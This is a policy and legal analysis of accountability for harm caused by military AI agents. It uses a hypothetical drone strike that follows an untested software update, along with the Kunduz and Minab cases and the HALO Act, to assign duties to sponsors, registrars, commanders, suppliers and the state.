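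Reporting to the legislature adds oversight by people whom the defence secretary cannot dismiss. Congress already receives notice of waivers of the senior review, and it could also require counts of approvals, refusals, failed tests and revocations for each sponsor. A sponsor with 400 approvals and no refusals would then have to explain that record. Preparing the figures would take staff time, and a detailed report could help an enemy. There is also a considerable risk of capture, because the portfolio manager can classify information about the drones and leads the department's contact with Congress about them. Other officials must coordinate with the manager before discussing the programmes with Congress. Legislators may also prefer not to ask about weapons built in their own districts. GAO should therefore receive the underlying records directly from the registrar.

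Congress has more leverage while the Pentagon still wants a law to establish AutoWarCom. It could grant the command power to buy and train only if an official with no responsibility for fielding approves its most dangerous agents and another can revoke them. Hegseth could avoid those conditions by delegating existing authorities instead, but he would still need Congress to provide the $54 billion.

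## Who answers when a registered agent causes harm

An office with a reason to approve a bad agent also has a reason to blame someone else after an accident. International law can usually hold the state responsible, but holding individuals responsible is harder because the gravest charges require intent or knowledge, and in a typical accident nobody had either. An armed force that wants its officials to answer for an agent therefore has to define each official's duties before an accident happens.

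### A strike after a software update

Suppose the army has authorised the armed river drones to attack military trucks near the crossings. On Monday the supplier releases version 5.1 of the model, which is better at spotting army trucks under tarpaulins. In the release notes, the supplier writes that results in low light "may vary", but leaves out a small trial at dusk in which the model labelled nine of 100 farm lorries as military.

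The brigade's intelligence section, the sponsor, wants the new version before the weekend and asks the registrar to treat it as a routine amendment. Testers repeat the standard daylight trial. The model mistakes 12 of 1,000 civilian vehicles for army trucks, one fewer than the old version, and the registrar amends the entry. The authorising official receives notice of the change and lets the authorisation stand. On Friday evening the commander sends out the drones, and one of them selects a farm lorry with a tarpaulin over its load. The operator, a sergeant, has fifteen seconds to break off the attack but doesn't, and four people die.

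| Party | What it owed | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | An honest account of how the brigade would use the drones | Asked for the quick route without mentioning dusk |
| Registrar | A correct decision on whether the update needed a new entry | Accepted a daylight trial for drones that also fly at dusk |
| Authorising official | A judgment on whether the evidence still supported an attack | Did not ask what had changed |
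| Commander | Feasible precautions before each attack | Sent out the drones at dusk without asking about the update |
| Operator | Attention, and an order to stop if something looked wrong | Perhaps nowhere, given fifteen seconds and a dim picture |
| Supplier | A clear warning of any fault it knew about | Replaced a figure with a vague phrase |
| State | Checks that work, and reparation if its forces break the law | Let an untested change reach armed drones |

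The missing test could have been small. If the true error rate at dusk is 9%, a trial with 100 videos has a 99.5% chance of producing more than two errors, which would exceed a 2% limit.

### The state's responsibility

Under the Hague Convention of 1907 and Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation when they break the laws of war. The state is responsible even when soldiers exceed their orders. It should also be responsible when software picks the target, since soldiers put the software to use.

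Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If they do and still kill civilians by mistake, the attack can be lawful. Much of the dispute over the American missiles that hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026 concerns this duty. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East Conflict* (2026) argued that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions there.

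In the river case, the army could easily have run a dusk trial, so the state probably breached its duty. The combined failures of several offices can amount to a breach even if nobody in them committed a crime. But this may not help the families much, because they generally cannot take a state to an international court themselves, and foreign courts usually grant states immunity for what their armed forces do in war.

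### Crimes, command and discipline

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The accused must generally have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Everyone in the river case believed the drones were attacking army trucks, so nobody meets that test.

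Recklessness, in which someone sees a serious risk and takes it anyway, is the harder case. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute's general rule seems to exclude it. So if the commander had known about the nine lorries and flown at dusk regardless, the outcome could depend on which court heard the case.

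On Minab, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there are "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, says the finding rests on a reckless failure to verify the target, and thinks the mission could have argued its case more convincingly. "Reasonable grounds" is well short of the proof a criminal court needs, and in the quoted conclusion the mission accuses a state without identifying a guilty person.

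Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes by people under their control. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if three things are true:

- The commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
- The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to.
- The commander failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crime, punish it or refer it to the proper authorities.

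The Cove treats this doctrine, set out in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, as the legal basis for holding commanders accountable for strikes that AI recommends. The doctrine fits accidents poorly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. The drone is not a person and the sergeant had no criminal intent, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. The doctrine would apply if the sergeant had recognised the family and let the attack continue, and the commander had then covered it up.

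Military discipline has a lower threshold. American military law can punish service members for neglecting a duty they knew or reasonably should have known about, and for causing a death through simple negligence. It could apply to both the commander and the general who let the authorisation stand, but it does not normally apply to civilian officials. At each stage of the senior review under Directive 3000.09, two of the three approvers are civilian under secretaries. A court-martial could in principle try the third, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for a careless approval, but the under secretaries would probably face nothing worse than dismissal by the president.

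### Suing the government or the supplier

American law lets people sue the federal government for some kinds of negligence, but not for claims arising from combat in wartime or injuries in a foreign country. If the river is abroad, the families' claims would almost certainly fail. Governments sometimes make voluntary payments instead, without admitting liability.

Suppliers became somewhat easier to sue on 22 April 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Winston Hencely, a soldier, was wounded in a 2016 suicide bombing on an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for Fluor, a military contractor, and Hencely sued the company for negligence under South Carolina law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*. Lower courts had blocked the suit because it arose from combat. The Supreme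 Court let it proceed, holding that wartime interests override state law only where the contractor's conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own conduct or decision".

If the army's contract required the supplier to report all test results, leaving out the dusk trial was the supplier's own breach, and the Hencely ruling would help the families. An older decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), might still protect the supplier if the army had approved a reasonably precise design and the software matched it. But that defence also requires the supplier to have warned the government of dangers only the supplier knew about. The phrase "may vary" is a poor warning when the supplier's engineers have a specific figure.

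The law firm Bean, Kinney & Korman, in *A Bombshell for Preemption Precedent*, expects the ruling to bring more scrutiny to contracts for services than to contracts for goods. If so, a company that runs a model for the army may be more exposed to liability than one that hands over the software. The ruling only removes a defence, so a foreign family would still have to find a court willing to hear the case and prove negligence with evidence that may be secret.

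### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that a manufacturer or operator can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may do things nobody could have predicted, so nobody can fairly be blamed for some of its actions. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His premise is that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. The programmers are not to blame if they warned that an autonomous weapon might choose the wrong target. The commander cannot fairly answer for a choice that nobody could control. The weapon can't be meaningfully punished, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

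In the river case, the gap in responsibility is smaller than it looks. The commander did not foresee the mistake, but the supplier had measured the error rate and the army's testers could have measured it too. Many accidents with today's agents would probably be like this. The argument that a gap exists is stronger where everyone did their job. Suppose the dusk trials had gone well, and the drone attacked the lorry because of a combination of glare, mud and an unusual load that no reasonable tester would have tried.

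Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in 2016 that such a death need not make the weapon wrong to use. A bridge built to a sound standard may still collapse with nobody at fault. They judge the weapon mainly by whether its risk is low enough and fairly shared, which makes regulators responsible for setting a tolerable failure rate and others responsible for meeting it. This is persuasive for soldiers whom the drones protect, but less so for the farmers, who carry much of the risk, get little of the benefit and had no say in the failure rate.

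Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That gives the public someone to hold to account, and a person who has accepted the blame may think harder before deploying the weapon. But if that person took every reasonable care, they would be punished despite having done nothing wrong. It would be fairer for the state to compensate victims' families whether or not anyone was at fault, and to punish individuals only for their own failures.

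### Blame and the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, warned that a human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure despite having had little control over what happened. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

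One of the clearest examples is from Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators also criticised how it assessed safety risks and supervised drivers. The driver was at fault, but Uber had designed a job that required watching a machine that rarely needed help, which people do badly.

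Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that a human in the loop of a military AI system may be "ornamental", and that people under stress tend to defer to a machine's output. Bode also argues that focusing on the last step diverts attention from earlier ones, such as preparing the data.

In the river case, the supplier had weeks to consider the dusk errors, the registrar had days, and the commander had hours. The sergeant had fifteen seconds and a screen that labelled the lorry as a truck. But the sergeant is the easiest to blame, because a recording would show only the sergeant failing to press a button. Investigators should ask whether a well-trained operator with the same picture and the same fifteen seconds would have stopped the attack. They can test this by mixing the recording with ordinary cases and showing them to twenty other operators,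 without saying which one ended badly. If only three break off the attack, the fault probably lies in the design of the job.

### How investigators assigned blame after Kunduz

The American inquiry into the bombing of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows in unusual detail how an armed force divides blame. On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship fired on the hospital, a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières, killing at least 42 people. Several of the failures could easily occur with an AI agent, though none was involved in this attack.

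US Central Command released its investigation in April 2016. The crew had taken off early, without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites loaded on the aircraft. The aircraft's equipment for sending and receiving data failed in flight. When the targeting system pointed the crew at an empty field, they looked for a building that matched a verbal description and settled on the hospital. They passed its coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had access to the list but did not notice the match.

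The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative penalties such as reprimands, counselling and removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges. The command did not consider the attack a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. It made condolence payments of about $6,000 for each person killed.

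Kunduz only partly fits Elish's pattern, because the blame spread well beyond the crew. As far as the public record shows, though, it reached only people involved in the operation, not those who had accepted an aircraft that could fly without its list of protected sites. Médecins Sans Frontières asked for an independent international inquiry but did not get one.

Even this much accountability seems uncommon. The New York Times obtained the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the air war in the Middle East since 2014. In Ramadi in 2015, a strike killed a child who had been mistaken for an "unknown heavy object" that a man was dragging. None of the fatal errors that the newspaper describes at the start of its account led to a finding of wrongdoing.

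After the bombing in Hencely's case, the Army concluded that Fluor had failed in its duties. That may well be right. But an armed force has less to lose by blaming a contractor than by blaming its own officers, so an inquiry into the river strike should examine the force's conduct as well as the supplier's.

### The HALO Act's designated commander

Section 3(b) of the HALO Act would require the defence secretary to ensure that a "designated commander" is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. This resembles Champagne and Tonkens's proposal and the accountable officer in Australia's AULA design.

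The U.S. Senate text defines the designated commander as the "highest ranking commissioned officer within the chain of command" with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. For the river drones, that could be a four-star general who commands the whole region and does not know that version 5.1 exists. Operational and administrative authority often belong to different officers, so two officers may fit the definition.

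This definition protects the sergeant from being blamed by default, which addresses part of Elish's concern. It does less to close the responsibility gap. The bill would make the general accountable "under applicable military and international laws", but liability under those laws still depends on what the general knew, intended or neglected, so the general could be named in the file without having committed any offence. The bill also requires the designated commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", which one person could do only in a very general way for hundreds of drones.

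The larger problem is that naming a responsible commander may excuse everyone else. Under Section 4 of the bill, three senior officials must verify that a weapon meets the requirements, but the bill attaches no personal consequence to a careless verification. Its record-keeping rules also focus on the weapon's use. Records must cover target data, the system's decision logic and the actions of operators and the designated commander, in enough detail for a later review. An investigator could therefore reconstruct the sergeant's actions second by second without learning why the registrar treated the update as routine.

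Congress could fix most of this with modest changes to the bill. The bill could designate the most senior officer who actually decides how the drones are used in that operation, probably the brigade commander. It could also state that the designation does not reduce anyone else's responsibility, and extend the records to cover every approval and amendment. Section 8 would already give staff who work on military AI protected ways to report safety concerns, anonymously where appropriate, so a tester who had asked for a dusk trial could raise the issue before anyone died.

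### Whether approvers should answer for their decisions

The registrar and the authorising official should answer for their own decisions, because they had the time and the evidence that the sergeant lacked. The Pentagon's ethical principles already lend support to this. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) summarises the principle of responsibility as requiring adequate care in developing and deploying AI, which covers far more than the attack itself.

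Officials who approve agents should not answer for every harm that follows. Suppose an official carefully approves 100 agents, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster, which is low enough to justify approval. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. A rule that punished officials for any disaster would end the careers of nearly one in five such officials, even though they had made no mistake. The others would learn to refuse approval, and officials who gain nothing from an agent already have reason to refuse too often.

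A better standard is whether a competent official with the same information would have made the same decision. The river registrar would probably fail it, since the drones' working hours were known and a dusk trial was an obvious request. The consequences should depend on how bad the lapse was:

| Conduct | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable decision, bad result | The dusk trial went well, and a rare combination of conditions fooled the model | None for the official; the army changes its tests |
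| Carelessness | The official did not ask whether the trial matched the conditions of use | Retraining, a reprimand or loss of the power to approve |
| Recklessness | The official read the dusk figure and approved the attack permission anyway | Removal from post, and military or criminal charges where the law allows |
| Concealment | The official deleted a tester's objection after the strike | Charges, whether or not the deletion caused any harm |

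The registrar has a narrower duty than the authorising official. The registrar answers for keeping the entry accurate, deciding whether a change to the agent requires a new entry, and getting warnings to the right people. The authorising official answers for whether the evidence justified the permission to attack. If both answered for everything, each could assume that the other had checked.

Several measures would keep this standard from making officials refuse requests by habit. Investigators should judge a decision on the information in the register when it was made, since almost any omission looks foolish after four people have died. Compensation should come from the state, never from the official. Reviewers should examine a sample of refusals each year, because a needless refusal can lead to soldiers' deaths without producing an accident to investigate. The official can also approve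 part of a request, for example by allowing version 5.1 to attack in daylight but only to watch at dusk.

Some officials will respond by collecting paperwork to look careful without taking care. A list of required checks makes this worse if completing it guarantees immunity. Completing the list should count in an official's favour, but one who ticks "tested" and ignores an obvious gap should still have to explain why.

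### What an inquiry needs, and who should lead it

An inquiry into the river strike would need at least these records:

- the drone's sensor data, the model's labels and confidence, and the exact software running on that copy
- what the sergeant's screen displayed, at what moment, and every command the sergeant gave
- the commander's orders, the rules of engagement and any legal advice
- every version of the register entry, including the request for a routine amendment and any dissent
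- all test results, including trials that someone stopped early
- the supplier's release notes, warnings and internal tests of version 5.1

The Cove suggests that every strike based on an AI recommendation should produce a short record of the model, its confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. Units would pass these records up for wider review. Records from successful strikes would also be useful, because they could show investigators whether the sergeant normally broke off doubtful attacks or nobody ever did.

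The army should also keep the old version of the software in working order. Investigators could then run both versions on the same recording, several times each, to find out whether the update caused the mistake. If the supplier has replaced version 5.1 on its servers and kept no copy, they may be unable to tell. Contracts should therefore require the supplier to preserve each version for several years.

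The brigade and the approving office should not be the only ones who hold this evidence. The drones' control system could automatically send its logs to the auditor outside the chain of command. After a death, the auditor should immediately freeze the relevant records, including the supplier's. Records can also help the injured bring a claim. The law firm Bracewell (2026) notes that Hencely's suit relied largely on the Army's own investigation, so a family that can't see such a report has much less chance in court.

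If the command investigated itself, the people who approved version 5.1 would decide whether to ask about the dusk trial. They could write an accurate report on the sergeant's fifteen seconds without mentioning the trial. But the command's staff have the clearances, know the operation and can start the same day, so they should secure the evidence and help investigators understand it.

The strike on the school in Minab shows how much depends on who controls an inquiry. US officials said the Maven Smart System helped identify priority targets in the campaign, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The military opened a formal investigation in March, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that it would interview everyone from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. By then, preliminary findings already pointed to an earlier source of error,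 an out-of-date Defense Intelligence Agency database from which Central Command had taken the target's location. The database placed the school inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, though a wall had separated the two for about a decade.

Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg and CNN, cites an official who told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation" and blocked others from looking into the strike. The report had been nearly finished for months by October, when Hegseth's advisers told staff that it would be withheld until after the November elections. It reportedly blames flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI. It does not appear to have been published by early December.

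Outsiders cannot tell whom the investigators hold responsible until their findings are published. "Too much reliance on AI" could refer to officers who approved targets too quickly, officials who put the system into service, or commanders who demanded more targets than anyone could check. The people who maintain the database may also share the blame. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency did not directly address the flaws in its databases when Bloomberg asked about them.

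The Pentagon has also lost much of the staff who might have investigated such harm. Asia Times reports that the administration gutted a programme meant to investigate reports of civilian harm and feed the lessons into training. An inspector general could instead lead an inquiry into a registered agent, with technical experts from outside the sponsor's command. The inspector would also need the power to question the supplier, and a deadline for giving Congress the full report and the public an unclassified version.

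Finding the cause and punishing people may call for separate inquiries. The American armed forces already do this for many aircraft accidents. Safety investigators promise witnesses that their statements will not be used to discipline them, while other investigators gather evidence that commanders and courts can use. A tester who skipped the dusk trial is more likely to admit it to the safety investigators, and the army could then warn the other nine brigades within days. Both inquiries should receive the logs, the register and the test results, so that promising witnesses confidentiality never hides what the drone did or who approved it.
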